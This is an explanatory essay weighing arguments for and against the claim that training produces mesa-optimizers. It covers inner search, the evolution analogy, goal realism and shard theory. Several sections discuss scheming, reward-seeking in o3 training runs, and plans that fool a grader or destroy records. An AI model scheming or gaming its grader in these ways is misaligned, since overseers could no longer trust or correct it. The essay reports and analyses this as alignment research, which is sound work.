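# Skepticism that deep learning produces mesa-optimizers

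## What a mesa-optimizer is and why training might produce one

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning system, usually a neural network, that itself searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well under an objective stored inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using "mesa" (below) as the opposite of "meta" (above). They worried that developers could produce a mesa-optimizer unintentionally, and that it might competently pursue something other than what they had trained it for. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope credit the 2019 paper with the modern idea of scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Belrose and Pope are among the skeptics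 who doubt that training produces such systems, or that an objective found inside a network would reveal much about what the network will do.

### How training selects a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are its parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random parameter values. The training software runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning,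 the network acts in an environment, a reward replaces the loss, and the updates make well-rewarded actions more probable.

Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs. The loss depends on the network's outputs, so two networks that work quite differently inside can have the same loss. Which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Much of the dispute over mesa-optimizers is about this bias.

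### The definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) gives it as a common example of a base optimizer, the process that selects the network. The loss or reward is the base objective. If the trained network also meets the definition, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective.

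Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar procedure without anyone building it in.

The definition is about a system's internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but it doesn't run an algorithm or compare options. Its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of most image classifiers, which gradient descent has tuned for low error but which do not in general search for anything themselves.

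In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why mesa-optimizers are defined by their internals even though developers care about what a system does. A network with an internal search and a network with a large stock of heuristics (learned rules that map features of a situation to a response without comparing alternatives) can behave identically on every training example and then diverge in new situations. Since researchers can't distinguish the two by their training behavior, estimating which one training will produce requires asking which internal mechanism the inductive bias favors, and they need a description of the mechanism to do that.

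The paper uses a maze example to distinguish the objectives involved. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes, and the base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so a different objective, 1 for reaching something red, would have produced the same rewards. If the developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or get lost.

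If an agent reliably heads for red objects, its behavioral objective is redness. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective as the one that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring rewards from behavior, would recover from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap trivially has one, because a reward of 1 for doing whatever the cap does would fit its behavior. The red-seeking agent has a mesa-objective only if it compares possible routes and picks those that end at something red. An agent with a fixed rule for steering toward red patches could take much the same paths without having a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it a failure of inner alignment when a mesa-objective exists and differs from the base objective. Outer alignment, by contrast, concerns whether the base objective captures what the programmers wanted.

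The requirement that a mesa-optimizer have an explicit objective drew criticism early. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett objected that most human optimization is implicit, so humans, supposedly the prototypical mesa-optimizers, would not qualify. In the comments, he described a small network that collects keys in a simple game. From outside, it looks as though it ranks outcomes by the number of keys, but a cruder rule, moving toward a key if one is in view and otherwise following the wall, accounts for its play.

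Another commenter replied that a system's search can matter even if the system doesn't search all the time. A prisoner who spends one hour a day planning an escape lives much like one who never thinks about it, but poses about the same security risk as one who plans constantly. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it. That is a substantial retreat, because the paper's arguments about what training will produce are about search.

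### The argument from diverse tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, and that these can come from training, which tunes the network's responses in advance, or from the network searching for a good action when it runs. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few rules give perfect play. For chess, Go and shogi, the best programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search.

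The advantage of search, on this account, is that it handles one situation at a time, whereas tuning has to cover every situation that might come up. A toy model makes the trade-off explicit:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with f(x) no larger than P

- N is the number of different task instances in the environment. The model assumes that each requires a completely distinct policy.
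- P is the total optimization power of training, in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the network itself applies to each task when it runs.
- f(x) is the share of P that training must spend to build a network capable of x bits of search.
- x* is the value of x that makes the bracketed sum largest ("argmax" means the argument that maximizes). The model assumes that training finds it.

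After building the search machinery, training has P − f(x) left for direct tuning, which it must divide among all N tasks. The x bits of search don't have to be divided, because the network reuses them on every task.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 bits and f(x) = 50x, so training must use 50 bits to produce each bit of search ability. Putting all of P into tuning gives 1,000/N bits per task, while putting it all into search gives 1,000/50 = 20 bits per task, regardless of the number of tasks N.

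| Number of tasks (N) | Bits per task from tuning alone | Bits per task from search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Tuning works better below 50 tasks, and search works better above 50. A mixture never beats the better of the two extremes here because the bits needed to build search rise in a straight line with its ability. If they rise faster as search improves, say f(x) = 2.5x² (again invented), then 20 bits of search still take 1,000 bits to build, but at N = 50 the best choice is 10 bits of search. Building it takes 250 bits, the remaining 750 give 15 bits of tuning per task, and the total of 25 beats either pure strategy. So the same model can predict networks that are part search and part heuristics, in proportions that change as the number of tasks grows.

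Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions, and its conclusion depends mostly on two of them. The first is that every task needs its own policy. If tasks share structure, tuning for one helps with others, and the effective N is much smaller than the number of situations. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, made this point with GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. The second is that f(x) does not depend on N. Readers objected that efficient search relies on knowledge of the domain, which training must also supply. A coauthor agreed that f(x) is not fully independent of the environment, but held that the argument needs only approximate independence.

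A more basic objection in the same discussion was that heuristics alone might reach any level of performance, given a large enough network. Another reader replied with a game where heuristics seem useless. On each turn a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function then scrambles the whole string. After ten turns the first bit of the result decides the winner, so a player would have to try out continuations. The objector accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of the word. The definition matters because the case for search is strong where situations share little exploitable regularity, and few everyday tasks are as irregular as a hash function.

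### The argument from compression

The paper's other argument does not depend on there being many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly all base optimizers to favor simple solutions, because developers may penalize complexity directly, the architecture may favor simple functions, and a network's limited size restricts how complex its solution can be. A search procedure can be a short way to specify complicated behavior, so this preference for simplicity could lead training to produce one.

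A network trained on a single long maze could store the route turn by turn, which would take up to 10,000 bits for a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions (an invented figure). A general procedure for finding a path through any maze fits in a few lines of code. If training selects strongly for short descriptions, it may therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one. The saving is largest in tasks like chess, where details vary but the overall strategy stays the same, and there is no saving for a classifier trained on random noise, which has no pattern to compress.

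"Simple" here means short to write down, and a short program can take a very long time to run. The strength of the argument depends on whether gradient descent prefers short programs, which is a separate empirical question.

### What the paper conceded

Hubinger and colleagues expected many models of 2019 to be "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", because developers spend far more computation on training a typical model than on running it once, and so can do the optimization in advance. They did not claim that the networks of the time were mesa-optimizers. On AXRP two years later, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" without a coherent mesa-objective, although it clearly had the behavioral objective of winning. In November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger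 tied the 2019 threat to heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, and wrote that developers had yet to encounter it in any meaningful way.

The paper also lists features of deep learning that count against search. A limit on running time favors networks whose answers were largely worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues even conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent also proceeds by small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none, so training may never reach a complete one. Finally, gradient descent sets each parameter directly, so it has no equivalent of the compact genome, which pushed evolution toward compressible brain designs.

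Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that pushes the world coherently toward an unsafe objective, and they assume that internal search is enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They thought this assumption reasonable, but their last concession, in a footnote, is that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

### Where a skeptic can disagree

These concessions leave room for three separate claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

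**Networks contain no search.** On this view, trained networks are collections of heuristics that different contexts activate, and a network's "goal" is an observer's summary of its behavior. Belrose and Pope defend a position close to this. *Clarifying mesa optimization* offers a milder version, using the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts shaped by years of careful calculation but does no calculation in that second. Researchers can test the claim by examining networks' internals, and a single network that plans is enough to refute the claim that no network contains search.

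A skeptic can accept that some networks search and still deny that gradient descent tends to produce them. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that modern training fixes the amount of computation in advance, so a network can't use the computation it needs for search to run a better direct policy. Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as agents in randomized mazes. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* adds that algorithms that optimize in a loop should be hard for gradient descent to discover at all.

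**Search does not guarantee a coherent goal.** A network might generate candidate plans, score them and choose the best, yet not consistently pursue whatever the score measures. Which plans it generates may affect its behavior more than how it scores them. Finding search inside a network would not answer this objection, which challenges the assumption in the paper's footnote.

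## Whether gradient descent favors inner search, and what evolution shows

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov replies that the compression argument relies on a measure of simplicity that suits human programmers better than gradient descent.

### The cost of running a search

The usual measure of a program's complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is roughly the program's length in some reference programming language and ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. Human programmers also favor short programs, because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this habit makes search look like the natural solution to a hard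 problem.

Gradient descent works under a different limit. The architecture fixes how much computation the network does, and training adjusts the parameters to make the best use of it. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results, which allows 5 billion operations in total. If predicting and scoring one plan took 50 million operations (an invented figure), considering 100 plans would use all 5 billion. The network could instead spend them on a better direct policy. Search makes a program shorter, but gradient descent rewards that weakly if at all, and search uses up scarce computation.

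Vendrov treats randomized mazes as an exception because they have few regularities for a direct policy to exploit. Search is then efficient compared with the alternatives, and even a weak preference for simplicity could lead training to favor it. Future training methods might also favor short programs by restricting how much information reaches the parameters, for instance if many computers trained one network over slow connections.

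The argument also leaves out control, in which a system responds to the gap between the current state and a desired one without comparing options. A thermostat does this with temperature, and a network could contain a hierarchy of such controllers. The network would then represent an outcome and act to bring it about without searching, so trained networks might still pursue goals even if Vendrov is right about search. Vendrov thinks control is less likely than search to go catastrophically wrong in new situations, for a given level of capability, but accepts that very capable systems of either kind could be lethal.

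### Whether training prefers compact solutions

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defends the compression argument. He expects one general search procedure to need fewer parameters than a large collection of situational rules. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. In a network with ten parameters, a solution that confines four of them to a tenth of their range each occupies 1/10,000 of the possible settings, while one that confines six occupies 1/1,000,000 and is a hundred times harder to hit by chance.

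Vendrov answered in the comments that gradient descent, as developers usually run it, favors small parameter values, which is not the same as favoring short programs. Vendrov also pointed to distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one. If training had produced a compact solution in GPT-3, researchers should be able to shrink the model by a factor of ten or a hundred, but Vendrov had the impression that performance fell dramatically after about a twofold reduction.

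Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a solution with half its directions free is a very broad target, and that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters that someone could delete. Bushnaq also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent features occupy more of the parameter space, and that a preference for small parameters might also favor such networks. Vendrov agreed that such an equivalence would be a crux. Neither cited a measurement of the quantity in dispute, which is how much parameter space search takes up compared with heuristics that solve the same task.

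### What counts as search

Wentworth's other reply is that Vendrov misunderstands how search works. People planning a trip to the grocery store notice that their calendar is tight, look for a free hour first, then pick a shop near wherever they will be. They don't list complete plans and score each one. Each step rules out a large class of plans without examining any of them.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Such a procedure can call itself on smaller problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first find one to Sacramento, using the same method with a different endpoint. Wentworth thinks this favors a search procedure that accepts many goals over one with a single goal built in.

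The procedure also needs heuristics, and Wentworth argues that these can be general too. One way to produce them is to ignore most of a problem's constraints and solve what is left. Ignoring the walls of a maze leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps in choosing which corridor to try first. Many heuristics also depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with very little free time should start with the calendar whether planning a meeting or a vacation.

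Searching the parts of a plan separately can take far less computation than checking every complete plan. Twenty bits of search by listing candidates means checking about a million of them. If the plan splits into four independent parts with 32 options each, 128 checks find the same solution. Real problems rarely split so cleanly, but the example shows why a system with little computation can still do a lot of search.

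Vendrov conceded much of this. In Vendrov's view, general methods for producing heuristics were a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. But the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can use the same parameters repeatedly. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, pass information through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters. *Searching for Search* (2022) likewise argues that if a search needs to evaluate positions at several stages, training has to build a separate evaluator for each stage, so the program is no longer compact.

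This obstacle has weakened since 2022. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, it runs the same parameters again for every word and can read what it has already written. It can therefore take many more serial steps and reuse the procedures it has learned. Part of any resulting search takes place in the text.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing, while Wentworth requires that it handle a broad class of problems.

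| Process | Search on Vendrov's usage? | Search on Wentworth's usage? |
|---|---|---|
| A* finding a route | Yes | Yes |
| A person planning a shopping trip | Hardly | Yes |
| A fixed recipe for solving linear equations | No | No, it handles one kind of problem |
| A thermostat | No | No |

Vendrov's efficiency argument is convincing against networks that list and score thousands of options, but it is much weaker against a network that, like a human planner, considers three well-chosen plans. Such a network could still fit the 2019 definition, and considering only three plans would not make it safe if its objective were wrong.

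The researchers who compared networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move take an intermediate position. They expect a messy stack of heuristics that borrows pieces from several optimization procedures, without a clean search module. They think mesa-optimization comes in degrees and that current transformers already do some of it. The important question for safety, in their view, is how far ahead a system can plan. As a test, they predict that GPT-3 uses different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and Go, even though one tree-search procedure could handle both.

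### How many different policies the tasks need

The 2019 toy model depends heavily on its assumption that every task needs its own policy. With 1,000 bits of optimization power and 1,000 unrelated tasks, search yields 20 bits per task, while tuning yields 1. If 20 distinct policies are enough to cover all 1,000 tasks, tuning yields 50 bits per task, more than the 20 from search.

The model also counts only the training needed to build search and leaves out the computation needed to run it, which is Vendrov's main concern. A network that could list only 100 plans would get at most 6.6 bits from search. That is far less than the 50 bits from tuning when 20 policies are enough, but more than the 1 bit from tuning when the tasks are unrelated. A fixed limit on computation therefore disadvantages search most where tasks have a lot in common.

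In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that the world favors generality because agents constantly face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. Wentworth agreed that his essay had left out this important point. But a new situation doesn't always require a new policy. For example, most sentences that people read are new to them, yet the same grammar covers nearly all of them.

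### The analogy with natural selection

Hubinger and colleagues' best-known example of a mesa-optimizer is the human brain. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its base objective is genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that organisms pass on. It produced brains that plan, but people use them to pursue goals other than fitness, and often use contraception. The example suggests that a simple outer process can create an inner optimizer without anyone intending it, and that the inner optimizer's goals can differ from what the outer process selected for. Some writers also cite the speed of human progress as a reason to expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

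Quintin Pope rejected the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, by selecting genes that specify a learning process and the reward circuitry that drives it. Each brain then learned from its own experience. In most species, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and only a slight change in the mix of genes carried over to the next generation.

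Pope roughly estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture let humans pass on part of this learning, which would otherwise have been lost. Even if only 1/10,000 of it survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes did. Pope thinks this explains the rapid rise in human capabilities without assuming that inner optimizers generally tend to take off. AI developers don't discard learning in this way, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result.

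Pope gives a similar explanation for human goals. Each person's brain starts learning afresh, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than one system that evolution trained on the savanna and then deployed in cities. It's no surprise that they behave differently, and the difference is weak evidence about whether one trained network will change its behavior when its surroundings change.

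To repeat the human case for the same reasons, according to Pope, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer whose own loss makes no reference to human values. The brain learns from prediction errors and rewards, neither of which refers to genetic fitness.
2. Give the inner optimizer about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer one.
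3. Let it run without supervision. Evolution doesn't step in when a person learns something that will reduce their number of children.

Pope considers this a terrible design even for a developer who cares only about capabilities. One method for training networks to learn new tasks quickly used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all the inner computation and got about the same performance.

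Pope's concept of an inner optimizer is narrower than that of a mesa-optimizer, because it covers only systems that learn, as a brain does, and learn far faster than the process that built them. A network with frozen parameters that compares routes through a maze fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer but meets none of the three conditions. If Pope is right, evolution is not evidence that training will produce such a network, but the other arguments for search are unaffected.

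In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected to each condition. He argued that an inner optimizer can be real without anyone building it deliberately or noticing it. It has to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, but requiring a factor of billions is arbitrary, and supervision helps only if it works. He also argued that genetic fitness does constrain culture, since groups that have no children tend to stay small, but that this has not made people care about fitness. These objections are fair if the conditions are meant to cover every dangerous inner optimizer, but Pope offered them only as conditions for a leap with the same causes as the human one.

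Mowshowitz also argued that evolution must provide some evidence about AI. If civilization had advanced gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the opposite result should be somewhat worrying. Pope replied that humanity's sudden advance supports a general tendency toward sharp left turns only if such a tendency would have made the advance more likely, and Pope thinks culture made it nearly certain either way.

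Suppose someone gives the general tendency a 20% chance before considering human history, and thinks the tendency would have made the leap certain. If culture alone would also have made the leap certain, their estimate stays at 20%. If culture alone gave the leap a 50% chance, their estimate rises to 33%. Pope's title is right only in the first case, which requires great confidence in one account of human prehistory. In the second case, the leap is weak evidence for the tendency, and a skeptic could accept it without changing their view much.

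### Whether long written reasoning meets the conditions

A commenter on Pope's essay later asked whether very long chains of written reasoning on hard problems "pretty much" satisfy the three conditions. Reinforcement learning now trains models to reason at length, often with a reward based only on whether the final answer is right. Such a reward does not include human values, so part of the first condition holds.

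The second is further off. A chain of 100,000 words gives a model 100,000 serial steps before the next training update, about 12,000 times fewer than the brain updates in Pope's estimate. Those steps also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so whatever the model works out is lost when the text ends, unless training builds it in.

Another commenter pointed out two differences relevant to the third condition. Training can adjust a model based on the content of its reasoning, whereas animals can't pass their experiences to their offspring genetically. A model also keeps what it has learned about human values after each chain of reasoning ends. The same commenter expected developers to move away from readable reasoning, because human language is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem. That would remove much of the first safeguard. For now, long reasoning resembles the human case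 in letting an inner process do more, but it doesn't involve the enormous loss of learning that Pope's explanation depends on.

### What varied training favors

Researchers have begun to borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology without relying on the analogy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes under selection:

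change in average trait = [ Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz) ] / average w

- z is an individual's level of the trait.
- w is its fitness, meaning how many copies it leaves.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.
- E(w × Δz) is the average effect of changes in the trait between parent and copy, weighted by fitness.

In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs can be treated as individuals in a population. Suppose half of them have some trait, and an update makes those outputs 10% more common and the rest 10% less common. The covariance between having the trait and the relative change in frequency is 0.05, so the trait's share rises by that amount, from 50% to 55%. In a small simulated policy, the researchers kept the reward the same and varied how closely a trait was correlated with the quality that earned it.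 Positively correlated traits spread, and negatively correlated ones declined. A trait can therefore become common because it is correlated with success, even if it doesn't cause that success.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs.

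The reasoning closely resembles the 2019 argument from diverse tasks. If 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 100 useful updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets one. A strategy that helps everywhere gets all 1,000 in both cases. In the 2019 model, search has this advantage because the network reuses it on every task.

But a model can have a general strategy without doing search. It could learn to look for clues about how its work will be graded and act on them. This heuristic would work in many environments without comparing plans. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another.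 Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often, which is good evidence that this training strengthened a general tendency to do what the grader favors. Either a learned heuristic or an internal search could produce that result.

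## Whether an inner objective would be the system's goal

A network could contain a search and still not pursue the search's objective. Belrose and Pope argue this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, using an imaginary system that plainly does search.

### The hospital planner

The system plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes several plans. A classifier, trained on past plans labeled by whether they led to malpractice lawsuits, estimates each plan's risk of a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest risk estimate. The system fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it generates options and compares them by an explicit score.

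Belrose and Pope deny that "minimize lawsuits" would be a good description of what this system does, because its behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. They compare the classifier to a Bayesian update, in which the language model supplies the prior and the scores shift it. Picking the best of N proposals can make any given plan at most N times more likely. If one proposal in 100 million is a plan to blackmail someone, a system that scores a million proposals has at most a 1% chance of choosing such a plan.

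A larger N loosens that limit, but Belrose and Pope still expect adversarial examples rather than schemes to avoid lawsuits. Adversarial examples are inputs that get extreme scores by exploiting a classifier's mistakes. The winning plan might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The classifier has learned simple features, such as mentions of cleaning and checking, that separate safe plans from risky ones in the hospital's records. A plan to hack the server would score better with more cleaning in place of the hacking.

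This reasoning depends on the kind of scorer. Suppose the hospital swaps the classifier for a model that accurately predicts what would happen if staff carried out each plan. All the figures here are invented:

| Plan | Share of proposals | Lawsuit risk according to the classifier | Lawsuit risk according to the outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate with the standard checks | Nearly all | 2% | 2% |
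| Clean the room and never operate | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Operate, then destroy the records that patients would need to sue | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.01% |

With 100 proposals, both versions almost always select the standard operation. With a million, the classifier version selects endless cleaning, while the outcome-model version nearly always stays with the standard operation. With a billion, the classifier version still selects cleaning, which is silly, but the outcome-model version destroys the records, which is dangerous.

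Belrose and Pope ask why a scorer that emerges inside a network should differ from classifiers that people train deliberately, whose highest-scoring inputs look nothing like competent plans. One possible reason is that a reinforcement-learning agent gets feedback on the plans its scorer selects. The agent acts on those plans and its reward depends on the results, so training would penalize a scorer that favored endless cleaning. The hospital's classifier got no such feedback, because it learned only from plans that people wrote. But training corrects the scorer only on the kinds of plans the agent tries during training, so the scorer could still be badly wrong about others.

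They also accept that a real inner optimizer wouldn't sample plans at random. They think any cleverer method would add its own biases and separate the system's behavior even further from its scores. But it could also bring the two closer. A search that uses the scores to decide where to look next can reach a rare plan without a billion proposals, so the language model's habits restrain it less.

In an interview on AXRP, Pope said that human values similarly combine a tendency to generate some plans rather than others with preferences among the plans generated. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that habit and convenience also affect which plans come to mind, and these hardly seem to be values. Pope answered that people call a tendency a value partly because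 they and others endorse it. If Pope is right, the scorer alone doesn't determine what a person wants. But people built this way still pursue aims for years, and sometimes scheme to achieve them, so the hospital planner's structure doesn't rule out coherent goals.

### Goals as causes or as descriptions

Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" to mean the view that a system has a true underlying goal that causes its behavior. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a goal is only an observer's summary of the behavior that a system's heuristics produce.

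Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because in the frog's environment the dots are usually flies and either aim leads to the same snaps. Fodor considered this a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, in replying that the frog has no goal that precise. Evolution only had the easier task of producing frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think gradient descent has the same task.

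But however fuzzy a frog's goals are, its nervous system determines whether it will snap at a black bead on a string, and something in the 2019 paper's maze agent determines whether it goes to a blue door or a red object. Reductionism changes how we describe these facts but doesn't make them easier to predict. Belrose and Pope suggest studying the behaviors in the training data, but they concede that it is a major open question which of those behaviors will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

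Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on scheming, replied that explicit goals do explain some human behavior. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to be there and believes the ticket will help. An AI that reasoned like this would have goals in a fairly full sense, whatever goals ultimately are. He also granted that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a thin sense.

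Some discussions of scheming describe a network with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that achieves whatever goal the slot contains. Belrose and Pope consider this design unlikely because it is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully general engine has to learn and keep information that is useless for its current goal, in case that information is useful for another one. A specialized network can exploit the regularities of its own task. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task usually works better in practice than assembling it from separately trained modules.

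Separating a network's goal from its skills is wasteful only if the goal never changes. Wentworth argued for general-purpose search because a planner constantly needs to solve new subproblems with the same method. Developers also train language models to carry out whatever task a user describes, which rewards some separation between the task and the skills for doing it. Full separation may still be too inefficient, but partial separation is enough for a network to apply its abilities to a goal that its developers didn't intend.

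### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Pope helped develop, is an account of what training produces. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, shaped by past reward and active in some contexts. For instance, a student who values doing well at school has a shard that favors plans leading to learning and good grades in a range of situations. A network's diamond shard might propose a nearby diamond as the next subgoal for planning. Shards can therefore use search, but no single objective has to rank every plan in every context.

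The theory relies on a particular view of reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update follows this rule:

change in parameters = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

- π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s.
- ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest.
- A is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected.
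- α is the step size.

Reward enters only through A, which controls how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the action. If an agent gets a reward for putting away trash, it becomes more likely to put away trash in similar situations. The rule doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone have it as a goal, but it doesn't prevent this either. Later versions of o3 sided more often with their grader, which suggests that some training does encourage models to seek a grader's approval.

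In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner uses this view to criticize the usual division of the alignment problem. One strategy based on that division is to find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that pursues only that objective. Turner thinks that neither step is necessary and that each may be harder than alignment itself.

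Suppose a developer wants diamonds and trains an AI to maximize a grader's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. The AI then cares about the estimates, so it will prefer a plan that fools the grader into giving a higher one. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will have such weaknesses, because the space of possible plans is enormous and the AI searching it would be superintelligent. This is the same failure as the endless cleaning in the hospital, but Turner treats it as a danger because a plan that fools the grader can do a lot of harm along the way.

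Turner would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly, using whatever rewards bring that about. Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though lifted paws aren't the goal.

Human values are Turner's main evidence that this can work. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing the activity of his brain's reward circuitry. Past rewards helped form his loyalty, but he now acts on it without regard to future reward. By the usual definition, his values are a failure of inner alignment. Turner concludes that anyone who insists on perfect inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

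Turner's objection is strong against one strategy for making AI safe. It is weaker as an argument about what training will produce by default, because a network might come to optimize its grader's output even if no one intends it to. Turner also leaves unsolved the hard problem of predicting which values a given series of rewards will create.

Turner expects AI systems to end up with many values, which would make complete failure less likely and complete success harder. But some shards might not last. Turner imagines someone who fears spiders, decides they are interesting, and gets rid of the fear through therapy. A capable AI could do the same to a shard that favors human interests, so a system that starts as a loose collection of values may not stay one.

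### A network that solves mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked for context-dependent goals in a real network. Other researchers had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

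The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, a bit more than a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. An agent that only wanted the shortest route would ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The network was apparently more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line.

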